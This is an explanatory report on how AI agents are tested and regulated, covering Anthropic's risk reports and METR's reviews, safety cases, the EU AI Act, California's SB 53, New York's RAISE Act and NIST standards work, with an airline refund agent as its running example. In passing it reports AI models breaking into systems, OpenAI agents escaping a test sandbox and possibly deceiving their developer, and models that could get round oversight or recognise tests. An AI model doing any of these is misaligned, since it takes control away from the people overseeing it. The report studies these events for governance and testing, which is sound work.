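METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion partly because of its own tests and partly because the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without credible reports that it had automated a dangerous field. In a March review of Anthropic's separate report on sabotage by the same model, METR (2026) wrote that it would have been less confident without several weeks of uneventful public use. Public use provides useful evidence about a model already in service, but Anthropic couldn't have had that evidence when it decided to release Opus 4.6.

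By August the evidence had changed, and Anthropic said that AI had made its internal research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Mowshowitz reports that METR estimated the speed-up at about 1.9 times and possibly as much as 3. He objects to Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold, and describes such decisions as "a function of vibes" because the company gathers a lot of data but hasn't said what result would change its mind. An estimate of 1.9 to 3 can't settle whether research has doubled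 in speed, so a company that wants a binding threshold has to decide in advance what to do when the estimated range includes it.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) looks more like an assurance case. Its section on misalignment contains eight numbered claims, many with sub-claims, followed by a list of ways they could be wrong. The first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to get round Anthropic's oversight without leaving signs. Mowshowitz (2026), in his commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that Anthropic admits many of the other claims would fail if this one were false. Much of the evidence for the first claim comes from tests, which a model with strong covert capabilities might recognise. He also doubts that the company would notice misbehaviour, since it found the first break-ins by its models only when it searched old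 transcripts.

Those incidents led Anthropic to rate the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" in its September system card for Mythos 5.1, up from "very low". They caused no catastrophe, but they weakened Anthropic's reasons for confidence. The change is hard to evaluate from outside because neither rating has a number attached.

### Are assurance cases worth the trouble?

The best-known failure of a safety case involved the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. One was lost over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. According to *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025), Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers and called it "virtually worthless as a safety tool". The MIT Energy Initiative uses the accident to illustrate a "paperwork culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments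 that a system is safe but do little to make it safe.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT and probably the most prominent critic of safety cases, sees confirmation bias as a main cause. People who set out to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is. A regulator who reads their argument may then adopt their way of thinking instead of looking for what they missed. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research that found it extremely difficult or even impossible to write a safety case without this bias. Anthropic's survey fits the pattern, since only staff whose answers suggested more risk got a follow-up message.

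Some safety engineers doubt that confirmation bias is specific to safety cases. Ladkin (2014), in *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, a discussion on an engineers' mailing list, asked why the people who approve civil aircraft parts don't suffer from it just as badly. A contributor to another discussion on the list, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, knew companies that presented the same evidence for the same equipment under both systems, and saw no systematic bias among the assessors. This evidence is anecdotal, and an assessor who shared the bias would be unlikely to notice it. But a scorecard doesn't protect anyone from confirmation bias either, and it leaves the biased reasoning unwritten.

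Habli, Alexander and Hawkins consider the risk of confirmation bias a credible objection, but they reject some others, such as the claim that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development, when it is too late to change the design. On whether the benefits justify the substantial cost, they reply that people could ask this about any safety activity. That is fair, but it doesn't show that safety cases prevent accidents. For the airline, the cost should depend on the stakes. Spending 200,000 euros a year on an argument about losses of 50,000 would make little sense, but a few pages with four sub-claims might cost less than the airline loses in one bad month.

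Independent challenge is the most convincing way to counter the bias, and the reviews of Anthropic's reports show that it can work. METR found the miscounted answer because Anthropic had named the survey as its main evidence and shared the details. If Anthropic had published only its conclusion, METR would have had much less to check. The airline could cheaply get some of the same benefit by asking an employee who was not involved in the project to argue against releasing the agent.

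Writing down doubts is a less reliable remedy. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic several times concedes a version of his objections without changing its conclusions. A recorded doubt is more useful if the company also records what it will do if the doubt proves right. Next to its doubt about the judge, the airline could write down how many planted errors the judge may miss before staff take over all payments.

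## What do laws and risk frameworks require to be measured?

The airline itself chose what to count in its safety case, how much money it could afford to lose and how confident it had to be. The main AI laws in the European Union and the United States don't set any of these for the companies they regulate. They require some companies to test for certain kinds of risk, and they determine who gets to see the results, but each company decides what result counts as a pass. Voluntary guidance is often more specific about agents.

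### High-risk systems under the EU's AI Act

Most agents count as AI systems under the AI Act, but the testing duties in Articles 9 and 15 apply only to high-risk systems. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), an agent can be high-risk in two ways. It can be a product, or a safety component of a product, that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as a medical device. It can also be intended by its provider (the company that develops it or puts its name on it) for one of the eight areas listed in Annex III, which include education, employment and the administration of justice.

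Refunds aren't on the list, so the airline's agent probably isn't high-risk. If the airline adapted the same agent to sort job applications, it almost certainly would be.

An agent built for general use is harder to classify, because its provider may not know what customers will do with it. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, such a system is high-risk unless the provider limits its purpose and excludes high-risk uses throughout its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer isn't enough if those materials show that high-risk uses are feasible and foreseeable.

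The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, narrowed the route through product safety. Under the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), software that only assists users, automates work or makes a service more efficient isn't a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The amendment also postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for systems in the Annex III areas and 2 August 2028 for regulated products, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 15*. Until those dates, providers don't have to test agents under these two articles.

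The European Commission's *Article 9* requires the provider to identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and test the system before it goes on the market. The tests must use "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's intended purpose, and the provider must bring the remaining risk down to a level "judged to be acceptable".

The words "prior defined" stop a provider from choosing its pass mark after seeing the results, but the provider still has wide discretion over the threshold and how to test against it. Suppose two companies each set a threshold of 1% for the same failure. The first compares the threshold with the failure rate in its test and passes after 100 clean runs. The second wants 95% confidence that the true rate is below 1%, and needs about 300 clean runs. Nothing in Article 9 favours the second method. A third company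 could set its threshold at 5% if it can argue that 5% suits the purpose.

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in these respects throughout their lifecycle. Providers must declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. *Recital 74*, which explains the law without adding duties, urges providers to make this information easy to understand and free of misleading statements. The European Commission must work with metrology and benchmarking authorities to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Harmonised standards may later define "appropriate" more precisely, but for now each provider has to interpret it.

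The consistency requirement may be weaker than it seems. According to *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025), cited by Gardhouse and colleagues, assessors typically measure consistency as variation in accuracy or robustness over time. An agent with a 70% chance of solving any task would do well on that measure if its success rate stayed at 70% for years, even though its outcome consistency would be only 0.16. Article 9 separately requires tests to ensure that a system performs consistently for its intended purpose, which a regulator could read as covering repeated runs.

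Deployers see the accuracy figures in the instructions. The fuller technical documentation is for national authorities and for notified bodies, the outside organisations that carry out some conformity assessments.

### The models that agents run on

The Act has separate rules for developers of general-purpose models, and these have applied since August 2025. The strictest rules cover models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. Article 55 requires developers of these models to evaluate them with standardised, up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, and to assess and reduce the systemic risks.

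A voluntary Code of Practice sets out how to do this, and developers can follow it to show that they comply with the Act. Those that do must assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control; offensive hacking; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks that arise from their model's capabilities. Tests must draw out what the model can do in practice, including with tools and a scaffold, which makes them much better suited to agents than a list of exam questions.

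Appendix 3 of the Code sets three conditions for the quality of these tests. The first is internal validity, which means that the result is true of the test itself and doesn't come from a flaw in the method. A hacking score isn't internally valid if it includes answers copied from the internet, like those CAISI found on Cybench. The other two conditions are external validity and reproducibility. A test is reproducible if someone else could repeat it and get the same result. These conditions, which Articles 9 and 15 don't spell out, address several of the faults that make good scores misleading.

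The developer defines its own risk tiers, linked to what the model can do, and adds a safety margin for uncertainty and future gains in capability. If it finds a risk unacceptable, it must restrict or withhold the release, add safeguards and reassess the model. It sends the results to the Commission's AI Office. According to MLex's *AI model developers see EU rules become clearer with scientific studies*, the Commission's research arm has published six studies of methods and benchmarks that could shape enforcement, so more detailed methods may follow.

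These requirements give the airline little useful information. Model developers must give the companies that build on their models a "good understanding" of the models' capabilities and limitations, but Gardhouse and colleagues find this duty underspecified. A developer might report that its model performs well on a wide range of tasks, with a few general caveats. The Act gives the airline few ways to demand more, such as how often the model skips an identity check.

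### Does the Act fit agents?

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that lawmakers designed the Act for systems whose risks stay fairly stable after release, and that agents' risks don't. They describe an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude run a small vending business in its office. Claude sold metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them and lost money. A later version did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the Wall Street Journal the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console.

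They consider accuracy a poor measure for agents because it needs a correct answer to compare against. An agent that allocates scarce housing assistance has to balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities, and no single allocation is clearly correct. They think robustness fits better because it concerns how behaviour holds up when conditions change. But the Act treats robustness mainly as resistance to technical faults, with backups and fail-safe plans as the remedies, and a backup system would not have stopped Claude from giving away a console.

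The objection to accuracy is weak for a refund agent, because the fare rules determine most refunds. Article 9 also lets providers choose metrics that suit the purpose, so a provider could test for skipped identity checks or unauthorised payments. But another provider could leave those tests out and argue that its metrics were suitable too.

A stronger objection is that the Act places most duties on providers, even though deployers often choose an agent's tools and permissions. The only duties on deployers that bear on performance are monitoring and keeping logs. If the airline raised its agent's payment limit from 100 to 500 euros, a wrong refund could cost five times as much, but the provider's test results would not change.

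The Act partly closes this gap. A company that has an AI system developed and puts it into service under its own name is a provider under the definition reproduced in AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024). A company that turns someone else's system into a high-risk one also becomes its provider. Since the Omnibus, the original provider must then supply documentation, disclose known failure modes and give access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that its system should not be put to high-risk use.

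Gardhouse and colleagues also point out that Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. They doubt that this captures unforeseen harms, such as the collusion between adaptive pricing programs that raised margins at German petrol stations. The article does require providers to evaluate risks found through monitoring after release, so a provider that missed such a harm at first would have to address it once it was found, if a design change could help. However, monitoring may miss harms that build slowly across many companies' agents, because each provider sees only its own agents.

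### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties apply to those with revenue above $500 million a year. It concerns only catastrophic risk, which is the risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The law doesn't cover the airline, because the airline doesn't train such models and its wrong refunds are far below this scale.

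AGORA's text of *California SB 53* (2025) requires a large developer to publish a framework that includes the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The text specifies no metric and lets the developer set the thresholds. When the developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The text doesn't require these summaries to include the number of runs or a confidence interval. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, the developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models. The public can't obtain the summaries sent to that office under the state's public records law.

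SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that without a strong requirement for third-party verification, the state may be able to enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. This seems right for test results, because an official who reads only a summary can't easily tell whether it misdescribes the test. The first public dispute came in February 2026, when OpenAI rejected a watchdog's claim that it had violated the law, as reported in Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (2026).

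New York's RAISE Act uses the same revenue threshold but doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027. Large developers must register with the state and publish a safety framework by that date, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). All frontier model developers must publish transparency reports and must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. New York also exempts the incident reports from its public records law. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

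On 17 November, New York's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). A new state office can write further rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists Illinois as a third state with a law on safety frameworks, transparency and incident reporting.

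### The suit against OpenAI

SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. KQED says the law's reporting duty covers only incidents that injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

The second reason is debatable. The statute's definition of a critical safety incident also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The exclusion applies only to this kind of incident, and only during an evaluation designed to elicit such deception. OpenAI was testing hacking ability, so the exclusion may not have applied. Someone would still have had to show that the agents deceived OpenAI and that the deception materially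 increased catastrophic risk.

The EU AI Act has a comparable gap. Article 2 excludes testing and development before a system or model reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. Article 55 does require developers of the most capable models to assess systemic risks that stem from development, but it sets no threshold for how secure a test environment must be.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 (ABC News, *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards*, 2026). The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition law and a provision on public nuisances, both much older than SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI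 misled the public by claiming to monitor its models closely and test them in secure sandboxes, while failing to follow its own policies.

According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Calculating a rate would require knowing how many tests OpenAI ran and what it counted as a loss of control. The state also accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knows of.

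A court has yet to decide these allegations. If California wins, a developer's public description of its safeguards could create liability even where no law sets a metric for them. Unfair competition law also covers ordinary businesses, so it could apply to an airline that told Californian customers its agent was safe when its own tests suggested otherwise. An airline would therefore have good reason to publish only claims its tests support and to keep the evidence.

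### Voluntary frameworks

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Under Measure, an organisation chooses metrics for its most significant risks, tests the system in conditions similar to those of its intended use, and tracks the risks over time. It should also document the risks that it can't or won't measure. The airline, for example, would record that it has no estimate of how quickly a fraudster could find a wording that works every time. NIST lets the organisation decide what level of risk is acceptable. The framework predates most of today's agents, and a 2026 profile from the University of California, Berkeley adapts risk-management guidance to them.

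ISO/IEC 42001, also from 2023, is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. The organisation decides what to monitor and measure, how and when, and an outside auditor can certify that its management system meets the standard. Because the certificate covers only the management system, a company could hold one while its agent regularly paid the wrong people, provided the company had set up the required processes and was responding to the problem.

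Singapore's guidance deals with agents directly. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the country's media and technology regulator, is for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build them or buy them. Version 1.5, updated in June, recommends testing four things:

- whether the agent completes the task accurately
- whether it follows procedures and asks for human approval when it should
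- whether it calls the right tools, with the right permissions and inputs, in the right order
- how it responds to errors and unusual cases

IMDA recommends testing the whole workflow as well as the final output. It advises organisations to run tests repeatedly, on varied data and in settings close to real use, and to test agents separately and together. It sets no pass marks for these tests. Once an agent is in service, IMDA says organisations should define alert thresholds and decide how to respond to each type of alert. For example, an organisation might halt an agent that attempts unauthorised access until a person has reviewed the case.

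In one of its case studies, Google and Singapore's government tested an agent that helps people apply for social assistance and found that it often included personal details the application didn't need. In its recorded reasoning, the agent sometimes treated these details as relevant or assumed that it had to pass on all the information it had. A score for completed applications would have missed this problem, and the recorded reasoning also helped identify a possible fix.

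Australia's addendum to its AI technical standard uses stronger language, but it applies to government agencies. They "must" test AI agents for robustness against unexpected inputs and evaluate how the agents interact with tools, memory and their environment. This includes measuring each agent's success rate, checking that it passes accurate parameters to tools, and testing whether it retrieves information from memory correctly. The memory test is a useful addition for an agent that keeps notes on customers between conversations, since an old error could affect a new decision. The addendum sets no thresholds either.

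| Text | Status | What to measure | Who sets the threshold | Who sees the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 9 and 15 | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | Accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and metrics suited to the purpose | Provider | Deployers see accuracy levels, authorities see the documentation |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary way to meet binding duties | Four named risks and any others the developer identifies | Model developer | AI Office |
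| SB 53 | Binding since January 2026 | Catastrophic risk, with no named metric | Model developer | The public sees summaries, the state also sees those on internal use |
| RAISE Act | Binding from January 2027 | Catastrophic risk, with no named metric | Model developer | The public sees transparency reports, the state sees incident reports |
| NIST's framework | Voluntary | The organisation's most significant risks | Organisation | Whoever the organisation chooses |
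| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary, with optional certification | Whatever the organisation decides it needs to measure | Organisation | The auditor, if there is one |
| Singapore's framework | Voluntary | Task execution, policy compliance, tool calls and robustness | Organisation | Whoever the organisation chooses |
| Australia's addendum | Addressed to government agencies | Task success, robustness, tools, environment and memory | Agency | The agency |

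### The airline's metrics against two of these texts

The airline could voluntarily compare its evidence with the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems and with Singapore's framework. A customer or insurer might ask for this comparison, and it would show where the airline's testing is limited.

| The airline's evidence | AI Act, Articles 9 and 15 | Singapore's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Serious wrong refunds in 0.2% of 28,000 runs | Partly meets the accuracy requirement | Partly covers task execution |
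| A check that stopped 91% of them | Little bearing on Article 9, because the loss is the airline's | Shows that a control works and that two AI models work together |
| Retests after all 12 known changes | Supports continuous review | Fits the advice on managing changes |
| A monthly alarm at 55 stopped refunds | Supports monitoring after release | Fits the advice on alert thresholds |
| No test for disclosure of passengers' data | Unmet | Unmet |
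| No comparison of wrongful refusals between groups | Unmet | No direct equivalent among the four tests |
| No repeated runs of the same request | Possibly unmet | Unmet |
| No test with faulty tools | Unmet | Unmet |
| No test for prompt injection | Unmet | Unmet |

The largest gap is that the airline measured its own financial losses, whereas Article 9 concerns people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Its agent could meet the limit of 50,000 euros a year and still treat some passengers unfairly. Suppose 2,000 of the 28,000 test requests are in broken English, and the agent wrongly refuses 3% of these but only 1% of the others. The overall rate of wrongful refusals is about 1.1%, which hides the difference. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits discrimination based on language, so the airline would have to take this result seriously. It could calculate the two rates from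 its existing runs once staff had labelled the requests in broken English.

IMDA recommends repeated runs to check whether an agent gives the same answer to the same request, and this needs a new test. Running 200 requests five times each would take less than three hours at the airline's pace of 10,000 simulated requests a day. A second batch with timeouts and wrong data formats would test how the agent handles faults.

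Testing for prompt injection takes more work, because the airline would need testers who adapt their attacks to its agent. The daily payment ceiling limits how much money an attacker can steal, but it doesn't protect passengers' data.

To test for data disclosure, the airline could copy a method from one of IMDA's case studies. Knovel Engineering tested an internal agent at the property company City Developments Limited, using seven user accounts and four areas of business data. Testers logged in with restricted accounts, asked increasingly indirect questions about data those accounts couldn't access, and compared the answers with those given to authorised users. The airline's testers could log in as one passenger and try to learn about another's booking. Seven accounts and four data areas give only 28 combinations, which is too few to rule out rare leaks even if every result is clean. The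 airline would therefore also need a fixed rule in the booking system that gives the agent only the records of the passenger it has identified.

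## How could standards bodies adopt agent metrics?

AI laws leave companies to choose their own metrics and thresholds, so two airlines could each publish a "consistency" score for their refund agents and mean different things by it. A technical standard could give them a shared definition, test or limit. Companies usually follow standards voluntarily, but a law, a customer or an insurer can give them strong reasons to do so.

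### What a standard can fix

A standard for refund agents could settle any of four things:

| What it fixes | Possible text | What the airline still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | A serious wrong refund is a payment of more than 100 euros that the airline did not owe | How to look for such payments |
| Test method | Test 2,000 requests that the vendor has never seen, repeat 200 of them five times, and have staff check a sample of the grades | What result is good enough |
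| Management process | Set the limit before the test, retest after every change and keep the records | The test and the limit |
| Pass mark | The rate of serious wrong refunds is below 0.25%, with 95% confidence | How to achieve it |

A pass mark means little without a defined test method. An agent with an independent 70% chance of success on each run would handle about 17% of requests correctly on every run of a five-run test, but only about 6% on every run of an eight-run test. With a pass mark of 10%, it would pass the first test and fail the second.

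A management process needs no agreed metric at all. That is probably one reason why process standards for AI came first.

### How a draft becomes a standard

ISO and IEC write international standards, and CEN and CENELEC write European ones. Their members are national standards bodies. A committee of experts writes a draft, the national bodies open it to comment in a stage called the enquiry, the committee revises it, and the members hold a formal vote. *AI Risk Management* (2026), a CEN-CENELEC draft now going through this process, lists members from 34 countries. If the members approve it, each must adopt it unchanged as a national standard.

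In the EU, some standards also gain legal effect. The European Commission first formally requests a standard from the standards bodies. Once they have published it, the Commission checks it against the law and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. It is then a harmonised standard, and anyone who follows it gets a presumption of conformity. A regulator who thinks the product breaks the law anyway has to prove it. A company can show compliance in another way, but it then has to make the whole case itself.

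A harmonised standard for the AI Act creates a presumption of conformity only with the requirements that its annex maps to its clauses. A standard on record-keeping, for example, creates no presumption about accuracy.

NIST develops guidelines through a shorter process, in which its staff write a draft, invite comments and publish a final version without a vote by members. The guidelines are voluntary, but NIST also uses them to influence the formal standards bodies.

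### Europe: process first

The first harmonised standard for the AI Act, EN 18286, describes a quality management system for providers of high-risk AI systems. According to the regulatory database Digital Policy Alert, CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took effect on 14 October through a Commission decision in the Official Journal. The Commission had asked for a new standard because the goals and definitions in ISO/IEC 42001, the existing AI management standard, don't match the Act's.

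A provider that follows EN 18286 can therefore gain a presumption of conformity for how it runs its quality management, but not for how often its agent makes mistakes.

The draft standard on risk management, prEN 18228, comes closer to agent metrics. It requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Its testing chapter has headings for a test plan, tests in real-world conditions and test reports, and an annex covers the evidence behind the criteria. No heading mentions agents, but the draft's definition of foreseeable misuse includes misuse that results from interaction with other AI systems, which is relevant to agents that interact with each other.

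The definitions do little to encourage the use of new metrics. A test report "may contain statistical analysis", so confidence intervals are optional. Providers have to take account of the state of the art, but CEN-CENELEC defines this as generally accepted good practice, which need not include research that is still experimental. A provider could reasonably argue that the Princeton metrics, published in 2026, don't yet qualify.

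The Commission also requested specifications for accuracy and robustness, the two properties closest to agent metrics. An earlier plan placed them in prEN 18229, the draft on trustworthiness. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities, shows that draft split into three parts, covering logging, transparency and human oversight. The sheet lists 17 of the European committee's 35 projects, and none of them covers accuracy or robustness in general. One covers the accuracy of computer vision, but it would not help assess a refund agent.

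The logging part may still matter more for agents than its title suggests. A tester can often spot a skipped identity check only in the trajectory, and a company that keeps no logs has no trajectories from real use. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* requires an AI system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The provider decides how much traceability the system needs, based partly on the harm it could cause. If that harm is irreversible, the provider must keep the logs until someone can identify the harm and its source. A similar rule would help the airline because passengers rarely report overpayments, and the airline might otherwise delete its logs before an audit finds the error.

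This part went to enquiry on 28 May 2026, and its catalogue entry gives 30 May 2027 as the publication date. EN 18286 took about three months from adoption to legal effect. At that pace, the logging standard would take effect in early September 2027, three months before the first duties for high-risk systems apply. Providers would have little time to change how their agents record their actions.

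Delays like these led CEN and CENELEC to shorten their procedure in October 2025. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes the changes. A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and the wider working groups would see each draft before the enquiry. If the enquiry went well, the members would skip the formal vote. CEN and CENELEC aimed to have the standards ready by the end of 2026.

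Several committee members objected, warning that a smaller drafting group and fewer stages would weaken consensus and could seriously harm standardisation, according to *Speed vs Safety* (2025), a summary of the dispute by the law firm CMS. CEN and CENELEC replied that the measures were exceptional and temporary, and that the enquiry would remain open to everyone.

The critics have a point where metrics are concerned. When the members skip the vote, the committee deals with comments from the enquiry in the next version of the standard. If a national body points out that a draft should specify repeated runs, the first version could still gain legal effect without them, and providers could build their test programmes around it. The case for haste has also weakened, because the Digital Omnibus moved the first deadline for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027.

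### The United States: guidelines and hidden tests

Most of the American work comes from a centre at NIST that began as the US AI Safety Institute. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and, by October 2026, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

CAISI's main document on test methods is NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, which covers agents as well as models. CAISI released the draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. Its three parts cover defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results, but it doesn't set a passing score.

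The draft is probably not final yet. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science still linked to the January version, and in early December NIST's list of the centre's notices included no final one. That list also omits the January draft, though, so a final version could exist without appearing there. A final version could carry a different number, since the centre's latest draft, SP 2400-801, is part of a new series. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced that draft, which covers tests of how much AI improves people's performance and is open for comment until 22 February 2027.

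NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), which began in February, seems a natural place to develop agent metrics, but so far it offers little on how to measure errors such as wrong refunds. It supports industry-led standards, open protocols that let agents work together, and research into how agents prove their identity. As part of that research, NIST plans security tests that would inform the protocols and help consumers compare agents. The first consultations covered agent security, and identity and authorisation. Slides from an April webinar (NIST, 2026) also list research on measuring and evaluating agents. The initiative may help the airline check which company's agent is contacting its booking system.

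NIST also writes "zero drafts", early texts that it hands to standards bodies to develop, and in 2025 it published an outline of one on AI testing. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a separate NIST draft from August, helps organisations design their own assessments of AI systems, including agents. It has four stages and lets each organisation combine tests to suit its aims. That flexibility would suit the airline, which has unusual fare rules, but it would do little to make the airline's results comparable with anyone else's.

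NIST launched the AI Technology Evaluation in July 2026 to compare AI models. Its road map (NIST, 2026) describes two kinds of participant. Data providers supply a dataset that nobody else can access and a task to perform on it. Model providers submit models, which NIST tests while keeping the data out of anyone's training set. NIST then publishes a leaderboard with each model's name, metric, score and uncertainty. Participation is voluntary, and the road map mentions no pass mark.

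NIST's testbed programme began with three tests and results from one model. The tests cover quantum science, genomics and public safety (Bennet, 2026, *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance*). NIST hopes eventually to have hundreds of tasks, and it has warned against reading too much into early results from so few datasets (PYMNTS, *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*).

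The airline could offer NIST a set of old refund requests, with the passengers' names removed, and learn how leading models handle them. NIST might decline, because it will at first choose datasets that are easy to add and likely to be useful. Even if NIST accepted them, the leaderboard would only compare models, not show how any of them behaves with the airline's scaffold, tools and payment limits.

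### Comments on AI 800-2

The consultation on AI 800-2 is a useful case of researchers trying to get agent metrics into an official text. Princeton University's researchers sent NIST a comment on the last day. They liked the draft's structure but objected that it concentrates on capability. NIST's own AI Risk Management Framework treats "valid and reliable" as the basis of trustworthy AI, they pointed out, so a guideline on testing should explain how to measure reliability. They went through the draft practice by practice:

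| Practice in the draft | What Princeton asked for | What it would mean for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Define objectives | List reliability next to capability | Measure whether the agent gives the same answer twice, as well as how often it is right |
| 1.2 Select benchmarks | Check that testers can repeat and alter the tasks, and that the tasks state limits on the agent | Include a rule that the identity check comes before the payment |
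| 2.1 Design the protocol | Run each task several times, vary the conditions and ask the agent how confident it is | Rephrase requests and make the booking system fail |
| 2.3 Track results | Track reliability as well as accuracy | Compare both when the vendor updates the agent |
| 2.4 Find bugs in the test | Warn that wrong answer keys can distort reliability more than accuracy | Check the answers before calling the agent overconfident |
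| 3.1 Analyse results | Separate variation between runs from variation between tasks, and report the worst outcomes | Publish the largest wrong refund as well as the average |
| 3.2 Share data | Treat the release of transcripts as a condition for checking safety and compliance | Let an outsider look for skipped identity checks |
| 3.3 Qualify claims | Don't present one run as proof of reliable performance | Publish the number of runs with the score |

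The draft already made many of these points in a weaker form. It described the number of runs per task as a setting that trades cost against uncertainty, and it listed worst-case measurement as an emerging practice. Princeton wanted repeated runs to become a basic requirement.

The work this requires would vary a lot. With 1,000 requests, five runs each make 5,000. Repeating all of them with new wording, new data formats and faulty tools brings the total to 20,000, which is two days' work at the airline's pace. The same rule would be very expensive for a developer whose test tasks each take an agent a whole day. Repeated runs also leave less budget for different tasks, and Mustahsan and colleagues found that a fixed budget gives a better estimate of the average when testers spend it on more tasks. To allow for both, a standard could ask for many tasks run once and a smaller number run several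 times.

A stronger reason for NIST not to copy the metrics word for word is that the Princeton researchers have already corrected their formula for outcome consistency once. A guideline that had adopted the first version would now contain a formula they have dropped. The requests about repeated runs, transcripts and qualified claims don't depend on any formula and look ready for a standard now.

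It is unclear what NIST did with the comment. NIST said at the start that the centre didn't plan to publish the feedback, so outsiders will have to compare the final text with the draft, and that won't show them why NIST rejected a suggestion. A formal standards committee is slower, but its members can follow what happens to their comments.

**Civil society.** Eighteen American advocacy groups sent a joint comment on the same day, complaining instead that a well-run test can still leave out the harms that matter most. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) describes trying out the draft on several language models that recommended houses to buyers. The Alliance looked for racial bias and for steering, where models recommend different neighbourhoods depending on the buyer's race. It concluded that the most consequential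 decisions come at the beginning, when the tester defines what to measure.

The groups asked NIST to explicitly include testing for discrimination in the objectives for systems used in areas such as housing, lending, employment and healthcare. Testers would look for different treatment of identical cases and for unequal results between protected groups. The groups also wanted stricter standards for these areas, benchmarks specific to each area, monitoring after release, and advice on what to do when a test finds harm. Without such advice, a testing guideline could produce a bad score that leads to no action.

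The letter calls for "mandatory" assessment, which NIST cannot impose through AI 800-2. The guidance is voluntary, so a company that discriminates could choose not to use it. NIST could still make missing group comparisons easier to notice, for example by asking testers to state whether they compared groups.

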